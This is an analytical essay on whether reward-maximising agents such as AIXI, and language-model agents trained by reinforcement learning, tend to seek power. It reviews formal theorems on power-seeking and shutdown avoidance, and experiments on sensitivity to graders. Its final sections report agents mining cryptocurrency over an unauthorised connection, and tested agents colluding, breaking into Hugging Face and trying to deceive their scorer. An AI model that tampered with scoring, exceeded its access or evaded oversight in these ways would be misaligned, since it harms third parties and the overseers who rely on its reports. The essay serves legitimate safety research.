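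The agent is indifferent to a region if it gives every state of that region the same score. Some critics of Omohundro, such as the physicist Frank Tipler, had suggested that powerful machines would simply leave people alone because resources are so abundant. Benson-Tilsen and Soares test this idea by asking when an agent would take resources from a region it is indifferent to. They call a plan a "cheap lunch" if it draws new resources from a region and uses up none, and they prove three results:

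- If a cheap lunch fits alongside one of the agent's best plans, at least one best plan takes resources from the region.
- If the extra resources also allow a better result elsewhere than the agent could reach without them, every best plan takes resources from the region.
- This still holds if the agent cares about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is larger than the most that the region's state could matter to it. If the region's score can vary by 5 points and its resources add 6 points elsewhere, the agent takes them.

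In the notation used earlier, the second result assumes that V(R + Δ) is greater than V(R) and that the cost c is zero, and it proves that an agent takes free resources that it can use. Delay carries no penalty in this model, because only the final state counts. But AIXI adds up the reward from every step, so time spent gathering resources can lower its total.

The theorems also concern only whether the agent takes something, so picking one apple from an orchard would count. Benson-Tilsen and Soares show an agent stripping a region completely in a toy world called the Bit Universe. Burning a bit there destroys it and yields one unit of energy, which is enough to change a 0 to a 1. Suppose people live in a region with the bits 1, 0 and 1, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible in another region, which starts with three 0s. It burns all three bits in the people's region and uses the energy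 to change the three 0s to 1s.

If the agent wanted only two 1s, it could burn one human bit and one of its own 0s, then change its other two 0s to 1s. It would have no use for the remaining human bits. The theorem holds in both cases, but people lose everything only if the agent always wants more. AIXI's reward has an upper limit, which makes it more like the agent that wants two 1s. However, AIXI can never be certain its reward is secure.

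Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply to Tipler that abundant resources elsewhere aren't enough to protect the Earth's, because the agent could take both. A square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day, and its living matter holds about 10⁸ joules of chemical energy. Anyone who expects an agent to leave this energy alone has to argue that it would lose more than it gained by taking it. This is a fair demand if the agent can use more energy and nobody can stop it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that an agent would trade with people if it gained more by trade than by force, but they expect this only from a machine that isn't much more powerful than humanity.

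Like the agent in this model, AIXI has unlimited computing power and stands outside its environment. Unlike that agent, it has to judge whether an action is a "cheap lunch", one that gains more resources than it uses. In the earlier example of two programs, expanding carries no penalty in world A but ends all reward in world B, so the theorem would apply only if AIXI could be sure it was in A.

### Counting reward functions

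Alexander Turner and colleagues asked what would be true for most goals in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), which became a chapter of Turner's thesis. The philosopher David Thorstad gives a simplified account of their model in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). There is a finite number of states, each with its own reward, and the agent knows where every action leads. It discounts later rewards by a factor γ. The power of a state s is

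$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^{*}_{R}(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big].$$

Here V* is the highest total reward the agent can get from s if its reward function is R, and the formula averages over many reward functions. It subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s now, because power concerns the future. The fraction in front keeps the result finite when the agent is very patient.

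Suppose the agent can move from s to any of n other states and must then stay there forever. If the rewards are independent random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the power of s is the average value of the largest of n such numbers, which is n/(n + 1). One option gives a power of 0.5, two give 0.67 and nine give 0.9, so each extra option adds less than the one before.

Swapping rewards between states turns one reward function into a set of versions. Here, a claim holds for "most reward functions" if, in every such set, at least as many versions support it as oppose it. Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate this with Pac-Man, who can go left and die at once, or go right and later choose between an apple and a cherry. There are six ways to assign rewards of 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes. Dying has the highest reward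 in two of them, and a fruit does in four.

Turner and colleagues prove that a state with more options has at least as much power for most reward functions, and that moving towards more options is optimal at least as often as not. "More options" means that, after some renaming of states, the larger set of possible futures contains the smaller one. An agent that stays off once switched off has only one possible future, so the theorems imply that most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown if another action keeps more futures open. The theorems don't cover resources, and Turner and colleagues only conjecture that far-sighted agents would tend to accumulate them at other agents' expense.

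AIXI has one fixed reward channel, not a reward function drawn from such a list, and it doesn't know what in the environment controls that channel. Each way of assigning rewards to outcomes is therefore a different environment program, and AIXI weights programs by length instead of counting them. Suppose three programs fit Pac-Man's history, and each gives a reward of 1 for a different outcome and 0 for the others. The program that rewards death takes 10 bits, and the other two take 13 bits each. Staying alive is better under two of the three programs, but the one that rewards death has 80 per cent of the weight, so AIXI goes left.

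Even if the programs were equally long, AIXI might not prefer having more options. Going left would give an average reward of 1/3. Going right would give 2/3 if AIXI could find out which fruit brought reward before it had to choose, but only 1/3 if it had to guess. The power formula takes the best achievable value separately for each reward function, as if the agent already knew which one it had. AIXI has to learn this, and extra options don't help it if it can't learn in time.

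A defender can reply that AIXI would have a reason to avoid shutdown whatever most reward functions favor, because a machine that has been switched off probably receives no reward. This is the earlier argument from securing reward, and it applies to AIXI better than the counting theorem does. But the argument gets no support from the theorem, and it depends on what AIXI expects to happen after it is switched off.

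### Counting sheep

Thorstad objects to the counting itself. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. On this reasoning, designers could solve the shutdown problem just by making Dreamland larger.

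A sensible agent would presumably see that the sheep-counting states are nearly the same and treat Dreamland like a single shutdown state. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this answer, but points out that it abandons the argument from numbers. If a thousand similar states can count as one, the fact that shutdown is only one state gives us little reason to think an agent would avoid it.

AIXI's prior supports this answer. Suppose Dreamland has 1,000 states, each with a reward of 0 or 1. A program that gives every state the same reward needs about one bit to specify that reward, while most programs that assign the rewards separately need about 1,000 bits. AIXI would therefore start out expecting all the states to have the same reward, even though the rewards differ in nearly all possible assignments.

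Defenders can still say that real resources such as money or machinery, unlike extra sheep, lead to outcomes that differ in ways an agent is likely to care about. This is plausible, but it replaces the count with a judgement about which differences matter to the agent.

### Agents that don't choose the best action

Turner and Tadepalli drop the assumption that the agent acts optimally. They consider any decision procedure with adjustable settings, such as a list of rewards or a number on a dial. A procedure is "retargetable" from one set of outcomes, A, to another, B, if every setting that favours A can be rearranged into one that favours B. If there are n ways to do this and they never produce the same setting twice, at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A.

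In one example, a dial runs from 1 to 6. Pac-Man dies if the dial is set to 1 and survives otherwise, so five times as many settings lead to survival as to death. A procedure that chooses death at every setting isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

What most settings favour depends on which settings one rearranges, as another of Turner and Tadepalli's examples shows. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the character has five possible first actions and, in the situation they consider, dies unless it climbs down. If the settings assign rewards to actions, most favour dying, because four of the five actions lead to death. If they assign rewards to the places where the character could end up, most favour staying alive.

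Whether AIXI is retargetable depends on its prior and its history. If it has learned which outcomes people reward, they can change its behaviour by rewarding different ones. With a dogmatic prior, it follows the built-in policy as long as it expects enough reward from it, so changing the rewards may have no effect. An AIXI that has taken control of its reward channel is also insensitive to what people meant to reward. It may seek power under every setting, but it would do so because it controls the channel, not because of the proportion of settings that favour power.

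### Four definitions of power

Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about an actual agent by rearranging its goals. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, replies by treating random goals as a way to represent ignorance. If we know nothing about what an agent wants, we have no reason to expect it to prefer one outcome over another. In his model, the agent maximises expected utility in a finite tree of choices and chance events with known probabilities. Its utility function is random, subject to three conditions: no outcome is more likely than another to get a high score, no range of utility functions has zero probability, and the agent is almost certain not to value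 all outcomes equally.

Each plan gives the agent a "lottery", a set of probabilities for the final outcomes. Tarsney measures an agent's power by the lotteries it can choose from and compares positions in four ways.

| When position X gives more power than position Y | What an agent with random goals does |
|---|---|
| X offers every lottery that Y offers, and others | Is more likely to choose X than Y |
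| From any lottery in Y, X also lets the agent shift the probabilities slightly in every direction | Almost certainly chooses X |
| X offers every lottery in Y and others, after some outcomes swap labels | Is at least as likely to choose X as Y |
| X allows shifts in every direction, after some outcomes swap labels | Is more likely to choose X than Y |

Gallow warned that if "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends without incurring costs, it is trivially useful. Tarsney replies that the results are simple but still informative. An agent that almost certainly prefers X would accept some small risk of a bad outcome to get X. He thinks all-purpose resources such as money and energy can allow shifts in every direction, though he admits this involves "quite a bit of idealization".

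Part of this applies to AIXI. If AIXI has a finite horizon and a finite number of possible actions, observations and rewards, it plans by calculating over a finite tree, using probabilities from its own beliefs. If we count all futures with the same total reward as one outcome, we can compare two positions, X and Y, where X offers every lottery over outcomes that Y offers, plus others. Even without assuming random goals, X is at least as good for AIXI as Y, because AIXI can choose the same lottery at X that it would have chosen at Y.

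The comparisons that swap labels don't apply to AIXI. On average, swapping "total reward 10" with "total reward 0" makes no difference to an agent with random goals, but a total reward of 10 is always better for AIXI. Tarsney also concedes that real choices rarely satisfy the two stricter definitions, since nearly every action closes off something. Seizing a power station, for example, closes off rewards that depend on people's trust.

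He also proves that no definition of power can both rank every pair of positions and predict what random agents will choose. In a version of his example with four outcomes, one position lets the agent rule out any one outcome, which leaves the other three equally likely. The second position lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, which leaves 1/6 for each of the rest.

| Agent | Expected utility if it can rule out one outcome | Expected utility if it can favour one outcome |
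|---|---|---|
| Values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Values one outcome at 1 and three at 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please prefers protection against the worst outcome to a better chance of the best, and the reverse is true of an agent that is hard to please. An AIXI that expects nearly full reward in most futures is easy to please, so it would value protection over new opportunities.

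Tarsney thinks the theory predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Hardly any position could be better for an agent, whatever it wants. He expects the theory to predict much less in a world where many powerful agents compete and a bid for power is dangerous. AIXI's formula doesn't determine which of these situations AIXI is in.

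### Does universal AI maximise empowerment?

Hayashi and Takahashi make the most direct claim about universal agents. They argue from Self-AIXI that universal AI would seek power even when doing so brings no immediate advantage in reward.

1. Let z be the agent's next k actions, h the history so far and h′ the history after those actions. Empowerment is the most information that z could carry about the result, over all the ways p in which the agent might choose its actions:

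$$\mathcal{I}=\max_{p}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{p(z\mid h')}{p(z\mid h)}\right]$$

2. The fraction compares how well an observer could guess the actions after seeing the result with how well they could guess them beforehand. The top half is hard to calculate, so Hayashi and Takahashi replace it with an estimate, q. They call the result "variational empowerment".
3. They set the top half equal to the probability that AIXI's policy, π*, gives to the actions. They set q equal to the probability from Self-AIXI's prediction of its own behaviour, ζ.
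4. This produces the identity

$$\text{variational empowerment}=\mathcal{I}-\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}D(\pi^{*}_{i}\,\|\,\zeta_{i})\right],$$

where D is the divergence between the two policies. It falls to zero as Self-AIXI learns to imitate AIXI, and Hayashi and Takahashi infer that empowerment is then at its maximum.

As in the example of the room with one door, closing this gap doesn't raise the true empowerment, 𝓘, which doesn't contain ζ. Variational empowerment can even rise while the agent loses control. Suppose an agent starts with 2 bits of true empowerment and a divergence of 1.5 bits, so its variational empowerment is 0.5 bits. It then moves to a position with higher reward, where its true empowerment is 1 bit and the divergence is zero. Its variational empowerment has doubled to 1 bit, even though its true empowerment has halved.

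The identity also replaces a maximum over all ways of choosing actions with AIXI's own way of choosing them. Suppose four buttons each open a different door and give rewards of 1, 0.2, 0 and 0. Empowerment here is 2 bits, which the agent would reach by pressing each button equally often. Once AIXI knows the rewards, it always presses the first button. An observer who knows AIXI's policy then learns nothing about its action from seeing which door opens, so the information is zero. The information under one policy can never exceed the maximum, but it can fall far below it, so it can't replace the maximum.

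Hayashi and Takahashi also use a softened version of AIXI that sometimes takes worse actions. With the four buttons, its actions would carry about 1.85 bits, which is still below the maximum. That figure is also for a different agent from AIXI.

The substitution in the third step causes another problem. The numerator should be the probability of the actions given their result, but a policy gives the probability of each action before its result. If k is 1, the numerator and denominator become identical, so the logarithm of their ratio is zero. By this formula, a single action would carry no information in any world, even one with four buttons and four doors.

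The term that Hayashi and Takahashi add to Self-AIXI's objective may even push Self-AIXI away from AIXI. They subtract λ times the logarithm of π*/ζ from each action's score, where λ is positive. If π* gives an action that AIXI favours a probability of 0.9 and ζ gives it 0.5, this lowers the action's score. In one place their appendix makes λ negative, which would push Self-AIXI towards AIXI instead.

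A simple example also contradicts the general claim. Suppose AIXI knows that a locked cell gives a reward of 1 per step forever, whatever it does there, while a control room with 16 doors never gives more than 0.9 per step. It chooses the cell, although it would have far more empowerment in the control room.

The informal argument that Hayashi and Takahashi give alongside their mathematics is their best defence. They compare two regions that give the same reward at first, but the second offers more actions and more to learn. AIXI would prefer the second if it expected to turn those advantages into reward later. This argument is sensible, but it makes control a means to reward, as Omohundro and Bostrom did. An agent with an explicit bonus for empowerment could seek control for its own sake, but AIXI has no such bonus.

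### From useful power to catastrophe

Gallow distinguishes the claim that power would be useful from the claim that agents are likely to pursue it. Thorstad adds a third claim, that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. This may be a good reason to expect restraint from many agents, but it doesn't apply to AIXI, for which the only downside of an action is lost reward.

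The third claim also differs from the claim that no amount of resources is ever enough. An agent that wanted only a limited amount could still cause a catastrophe if it needed all the energy that people live on. The agent in the earlier example, which was protecting its reward channel, stopped at 99 units, but it could still take everything from people who had only 50 units between them. An agent that never stopped acquiring resources could do less harm, at least for a while, if it started somewhere people didn't need.

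Thorstad argues that Turner and colleagues' theorems don't establish this third claim. In their sense, an agent gains power whenever it becomes better able to reach its goals, which might be to save the whales. Power in Tarsney's sense need not leave anyone else worse off either. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would accept any toppings one of them suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way. Cohen and colleagues expect this when an agent and its operators both want control of its reward.

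According to Thorstad, Gallow's work on random desires finds some tendency to keep options open. But Gallow points out that disempowering people might close off options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with. Tending to keep options open is also different from tending to make as sure as possible that they stay open. For example, an agent might choose not to burn a bridge but also not post guards on it. Gallow concludes that showing that agents would seek power in a troubling way requires further assumptions about what they want.

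Tarsney replies that even a 50 per cent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. This is reasonable as a point about risk, but he also says it would be most interesting to know the chance that such an agent seeks power when it will probably fail and failure would leave it worse off. He leaves calculating that to future work. We can't calculate this chance for AIXI by assuming random desires, because the uncertainty is about its environment, not about what it wants.

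Thorstad expects that a capable agent with reasonable training would learn that disempowering people is wrong. Marklund and colleagues (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give reasons to doubt this for an extremely capable agent with a fixed objective that scores only outcomes. They prove that a safe objective must contain at least a certain amount of information about what its designers want:

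$$I(r^{*};\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{d}{p}$$

Here r* is what the designers want, r̂ is the objective they give the agent, and I is the information that r̂ contains about r*. The quantity p is the average chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried, taken for the outcome where that average is highest. The quantity d measures how far a safe result is from what an arbitrary objective would achieve. If a safe score is 0.5, an arbitrary objective scores about 0.01, and p is one in a million, then d is about 2.3 bits, and the objective must contain at least 2.3 million bits (about 290 kilobytes) of information about what the designers want. Marklund and colleagues expect realistic cases to need far more, because describing a single safe outcome might take terabytes.

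The theorem assumes that the agent knows its environment, and that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about how good any other is, though people can usually generalise from one disaster to similar ones. A second theorem allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes, and Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement would probably still be very large. But both theorems concern bad outcomes in general, and an agent could cause a bad outcome without acquiring power or many resources.

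Marklund and colleagues suggest that designers could reduce the danger by correcting the objective as the agent acts. People can keep changing what they reward AIXI for, but its objective is always the reward it receives, so the correction works only while they still control the reward channel.

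## Do trained AI systems resemble AIXI enough for the argument to apply?

AIXI pursues reward because its formula maximises reward. Developers also use reward to train language models, but nobody writes the trained model's goal into a formula. Only experiments can show what such a model pursues, or whether it pursues anything consistently.

### How reward changes a language model

After pretraining, which Genewein and colleagues compare to universal prediction, developers usually train a language model on examples of good answers. They then train it with reinforcement learning, in which a program or another model scores what the language model does.

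*Let It Flow* (2025), a paper from an Alibaba-affiliated team, describes ROME, a language-model agent that went through all these stages. During reinforcement learning, ROME wrote commands, read the results and continued until the episode ended. The training system then scored the whole attempt and adjusted the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The team used about 2,000 tasks that a computer could check, and added the test files only after the agent had finished.

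The team's method began as a variant of REINFORCE, one of the simplest reinforcement learning algorithms. In its basic form, REINFORCE changes the weights θ after each episode by

$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\,R\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\text{actions taken}).$$

Here R is the reward for the episode and α sets the size of the step. The remaining factor is the direction of change in the weights that makes the agent's actions more likely. Suppose an agent has two equally likely actions, each controlled by its own weight, and α is 1. If it takes the first action and receives a reward of 1, the probability of that action rises from 50 to 73 per cent. A reward of 0.5 would raise it to 62 per cent, and a reward of 0 would leave it unchanged.

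AIXI plans by choosing actions that maximise its expected total reward. The training algorithm REINFORCE uses the reward only to scale a change to the network after the agent has acted. The network need not receive the reward as an input or represent it at all.

This matters a lot for plans the agent has never tried. Suppose honest work earns a reward of 0.5 and tampering with the score would earn 1, but the agent has a one-in-a-million chance of tampering in any episode. Over 10,000 episodes, the chance that it ever tampers is about 1 per cent. If it never does, the higher reward has no effect on its training. AIXI, however, can work out what reward tampering would earn without having tried it.

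### What the argument needs

For the argument about AIXI and resources to carry over, a trained agent needs five things.

| What the argument needs | AIXI | Language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Reward is what the agent pursues | Yes, by definition | Disputed |
| A long horizon | Only if the designer chooses one | Training typically scores one episode at a time, but some agents work on a task for days |
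| Planning with a model of the world | Yes, by exhaustive search | Partly: the design doesn't require it, but agents write out plans and revise them |
| Beliefs good enough to find a plan for gaining resources | Not guaranteed, because they depend on the reference machine and the history | Broad knowledge from pretraining, with some serious mistakes |
| Means to act | Not guaranteed | Varies with the agent's tools and permissions, though some agents have got past their restrictions |

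AIXI's definition guarantees only that it plans and pursues reward. Language-model agents can have the other three to a considerable degree, and developers have commercial reasons to extend them, since an agent is more useful if it works for longer and has more information and better tools.

The horizon is the hardest of these to judge. ROME's training, like BoMAI's, gives no credit for benefits that arrive after the episode. But BoMAI also needed its sealed room, and its designers built the short horizon into how it plans. A network trained on separate episodes might still learn to pursue a goal that extends beyond them.

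### Does reward become the goal?

Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) is the best-known case against treating reward as the goal. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. He doesn't expect reinforcement learning to generally produce such agents.

In one of his examples, a person trains an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led up to it, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. Later, the AI learns that the button exists and what it does. By then its decisions depend on rubbish, so this knowledge gives it no reason to press the button. It may even have a reason not to, because pressing the button would train the AI to press buttons, and less rubbish would then end up in the bin.

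A common objection is that training selects agents that earn a lot of reward. Turner answers that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. For example, if agents earn reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, an agent that seeks red objects earns as much as one that seeks reward. Similarly, evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, but that didn't become most people's overriding aim.

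Simple agents have shown this kind of mismatch. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game but learned to run to the right instead. It learned neither to seek reward nor to collect the coin.

Turner argues that AIXI's behaviour has little practical relevance, because he knows of no real training method that approaches AIXI in the limit. This is a reasonable objection to treating a language model as an early version of AIXI. Self-AIXI does converge to AIXI under certain assumptions, but developers don't train language models by its method. Turner does accept that AIXI itself would kill people and then wirehead forever, unless its reward were something like a constant. That claim is too strong, since an AIXI with a dogmatic prior might never interfere with its reward.

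In a note added to the essay in 2023, Turner restricts it to methods like REINFORCE, which don't build a separate model of the environment. He expects agents to develop some weaker interest in reward, and thinks training on many different tasks might strengthen it, because reward is what the tasks have in common. He also says he had not yet analysed models that learn from text before reinforcement learning begins. Such models already contain a concept of reward, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. Turner has since accepted that this makes reward-seeking more likely than he believed in 2022, though he still predicts ordinary training won't produce a reward optimizer.

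Cohen replies to Turner in a follow-up essay to the paper that gave the camera example. He concedes that an agent could become superhuman at chess by trying to win, without thinking about reward. But he imagines an agent that has to play a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it must notice what earned reward in the first few rounds, form a theory of why, and act on that theory. Cohen concludes that an agent that scores well in new situations must be able to pursue reward deliberately, and that it would probably find the same strategy useful elsewhere. He thinks it doesn't matter whether the agent values reward for its own sake or pursues it for some deeper reason, because it would behave the same way.

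Cohen is right that an agent in an unfamiliar game has to find out what counts as success, but that doesn't settle whether it would count cheating. Critics of his essay point out that a human player can try hard for a high score without wanting to get it by tampering with the game. Suppose an agent trains on 1,000 games, and cheating is possible in only one of them, where it raises the score from 0.6 to 1. An agent that cheats whenever it can averages only 0.0004 more per game than one that always plays fairly, so training hardly favours cheating. If cheating raised the score by as much in half the games, the difference would be 0.2.

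The two also disagree about whether human motivation is good evidence about AI. Turner thinks that most people learn to care about things like their dogs through reinforcement, and that these values keep them from seeking reward itself. Cohen objects that people have many innate drives, so their lack of interest in reward is weak evidence about an agent shaped by reward alone. Language models fit neither description well, because pretraining gives them dispositions that reward didn't create, similar to people's innate drives, but also teaches them what reward is.

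Even if Turner is right, a trained agent could still gather resources. His essay quotes Quintin Pope, who helped develop its ideas, as saying that an AI would probably want control of the reward button to stop anyone from changing its values. Such an agent would seek power to protect whatever goal it had learned.

An agent could also learn to gather things as an end in itself. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Another agent learned to cut down trees as fast as possible, and went on to destroy whole forests in new environments. Neither agent needed to calculate that keys or wood would be useful later. Such an agent isn't pursuing reward, so the ceiling on AIXI's reward gives no reason to expect it to stop. Thorstad doubts that we can learn much from these examples about far more knowledgeable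 systems, which can explain why collecting keys and ignoring the chests would be a mistake.

### An observation that would separate the two views

Turner's definition suggests testing whether an agent would rather get reward without doing the task or do the task without getting reward. The test should cover many kinds of task and use an agent that nobody has told to maximise reward. However, an agent might choose reward only because it expects training to change it if it scores badly. Højmark and colleagues call this instrumental reward-seeking, and they call seeking reward as an end in itself terminal reward-seeking. A second test could distinguish the two by convincing the agent that its training is over and that nobody will use its score.

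| What the agent pursues | Its choice during training | Its choice once it believes that scores have no consequences |
|---|---|---|
| The task | The task | The task |
| Reward as an end | Reward | Reward |
| Reward as protection against being changed | Reward | Whatever else it wants |

Cohen's argument predicts that a sufficiently capable agent would choose reward in the first test, and Turner's predicts that it usually wouldn't. For the argument about AIXI and resources to apply, the agent would also have to give up something now to secure reward later. An agent that cares only about passing the current test has little reason to acquire resources.

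### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The closest existing experiment is by Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research. They measure how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes is rewarded by its grader, the process that scores its work.

The researchers take two copies of the same model and train each on a different set of invented documents. According to one set, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. Each copy then gets a coding task that it can finish only by breaking a promise it made to a supervisor. The researchers use training rather than stating the grader's preference in the prompt because a model might disbelieve the statement or recognise it as a test. In one example, a newer OpenAI model did treat such a contrast between preferences as a test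 and submitted the code that users would prefer.

The team applied the method to checkpoints (versions saved during training) of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise, based on about 300 attempts per result.

| o3 checkpoint | When it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task | When it believed that the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
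|---|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's honesty therefore depended heavily on whether it believed honesty would score well. Across 14 coding evaluations, the checkpoints also became more sensitive on average to the grader's coding style preferences as training went on. Their sensitivity to disagreements between other authorities changed much less, so they weren't just becoming more obedient to whatever the documents contained.

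Training that rewards cheating had a similar effect. The researchers compared the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b with a version that someone else had trained to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the ordinary model and 86 in the version trained to cheat. This fits the example of the 1,000 games, in which training favours cheating only if cheating is often rewarded.

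The results count against a strong version of Turner's view, in which reinforcement learning would leave models indifferent to what the grader wants. But they don't show that the models meet his definition of a reward optimizer. The promise experiment makes the model choose between reward and honesty, but the rewarded option also finishes the task. A model that had learned to find out what its grader wants and deliver it would behave the same way, without valuing the reward signal.

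A few of the team's other examples come closer. In one, which the researchers picked by hand, a user asked a late checkpoint for an odd number, but the accompanying data showed that the grader rewarded even ones. The model abandoned the user's task and did what the grader rewarded. On evaluations designed to detect reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent of runs. That is frequent, but hardly the reliable preference in Turner's definition.

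The checkpoints were trained for capability alone, without safety training, so the figures don't describe the released o3. The experiments also didn't test for an interest in resources. The late checkpoint broke a promise to complete a single task and had no opportunity to secure its future scores.

### Power-seeking answers over the course of training

If training with reward steadily pushed models towards power-seeking, later checkpoints should show more of it. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) looked for this trend in OLMo-3-7B-Think, an openly released reasoning model. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's output, such as its answer to a mathematics problem.

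Sixteen checkpoints each responded to the same 76 tasks from a benchmark called InstrumentalEval. The tasks cover evading shutdown, hacking, running copies of oneself, hiding unwanted behaviour, deception, and pretending to be aligned. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged whether each answer expressed reasoning of this kind.

| Checkpoint | Tasks with such an answer, out of 76 | Share | 95% confidence interval |
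|---|---|---|---|
| After training on example answers | 19 | 25.0% | 15.8–35.5% |
| After training on preferred answers | 29 | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 | 46.1% | 34.2–57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 17 | 22.4% | 13.2–31.6% |
| Final version | 9 | 11.8% | 5.3–19.7% |

Part of the rise came before reinforcement learning, when developers trained the model to favour preferred answers over rejected ones. The final version gave fewer such answers than the model did before either stage. In a preliminary comparison of a larger, 32-billion-parameter version, the share fell from 35.5 per cent before reinforcement learning to 22.4 per cent at the end.

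Alparslan and colleagues also checked whether the wording of the tasks explained the trend. They labelled 41 of the 76 prompts as harmful in tone. Harmful tone and two other features of the wording together explained only 15 per cent of the variation in scores. When they removed the part of the scores that predicted a harmful tone, the remaining scores fell by the same amount from the first checkpoint to the last.

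A bigger uncertainty is what the judges were measuring. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on 69 per cent of answers on average, but on only 55 per cent at step 200, where the share peaked, and on 88 per cent for the final version. The direction of the change is therefore more trustworthy than the size of the peak. The researchers also limited every response to 1,024 tokens (short pieces of text). If the later checkpoints reasoned for longer, the limit may have cut off some answers before they reached anything the judge would have counted.

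The decline is evidence against the simple prediction that more reinforcement learning always brings more power-seeking. But it is little evidence about whether the model pursues reward, because an agent that cared only about reward would have no use for power in a mathematics exercise it could complete by giving the right answer. The benchmark also records what a model writes in response to a story, while the argument about AIXI concerns what an agent does when it has real means to act.

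### An agent that mined cryptocurrency

ROME did have such means. While the team was running it on tasks, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. The team first suspected a wrong setting or an outside attacker. But the violations recurred across several runs, and the team compared the firewall's timestamps with its own records and found that the violations coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code.

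*Let It Flow* reports that the agent opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer and diverted processors from training to cryptocurrency mining. Neither action was requested in the prompts or needed for the tasks. The paper calls them "instrumental side effects" of reinforcement learning.

Of all the evidence about current systems, this incident looks most like open-ended accumulation. The agent took computing power to make money, and both are useful for almost any goal. It was not gathering resources for its assigned task, and the team doesn't report that the agent interfered with its scoring.

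But calling the mining "instrumental" implies that it was a means to something, and the team doesn't identify what. The reward depended on the task, and mining used processors without helping to complete it. An agent that maximised its reward for the episode would have had no reason to mine unless it could turn the money into a higher score before the episode ended. The argument about AIXI therefore explains the incident only if the agent planned further ahead than its training rewarded and had some later use for the money.

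There are simpler possible explanations. ROME had learned from about a million code repositories and a large collection of recorded command sessions, so it may have reproduced a familiar pattern of commands. Reinforcement learning can also strengthen a useless action that happens to occur in a successful attempt, because REINFORCE makes everything the agent did in that attempt more likely. The report gives no count of the mining episodes and no comparison with the model before reinforcement learning. It also doesn't establish who would have received the money or whether the agent ever tried to use it. An agent that tracked its earnings and spent them on more computing power would be much better evidence of accumulation than one that only started a mining program.

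### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined what the agents did and why (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning.

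The agents were taking a cybersecurity test in which each had to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. OpenAI meant to keep them isolated, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Faults in the test made many agents' tasks impossible, so they could pass only by cheating.

Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the required data without doing the tasks. But they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the data, so they spent days looking for ways to deceive that check. METR understands that OpenAI hadn't implemented the check, so their original cheat would have worked. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, mainly in the hope of learning how the scorer worked.

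This large-scale interference with scoring resembles the behaviour that Cohen predicts. The agents formed theories about what determined their scores and tried to intervene in that process. They also gathered resources, including passwords, access to other computers and administrator rights, and as far as METR could tell, they did so mostly for the sake of the score. The attack slowed after many runs had ended and the break-in had produced nothing useful about the scorer.

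In other respects the agents behaved unlike AIXI. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own task, in order to give the others information. An agent that maximised its own score would refuse an experiment that reduced its chance of passing from, say, 5 per cent to 1 per cent. Other agents thought they had nothing to lose, because they had already seen the required data and believed that this disqualified them. That would make a score-maximiser indifferent to helping, but it doesn't explain why the agents helped. Some agents arranged for information to reach the group after their own runs had ended. METR found that agents joined the attack partly because they were generally inclined to help their peers.

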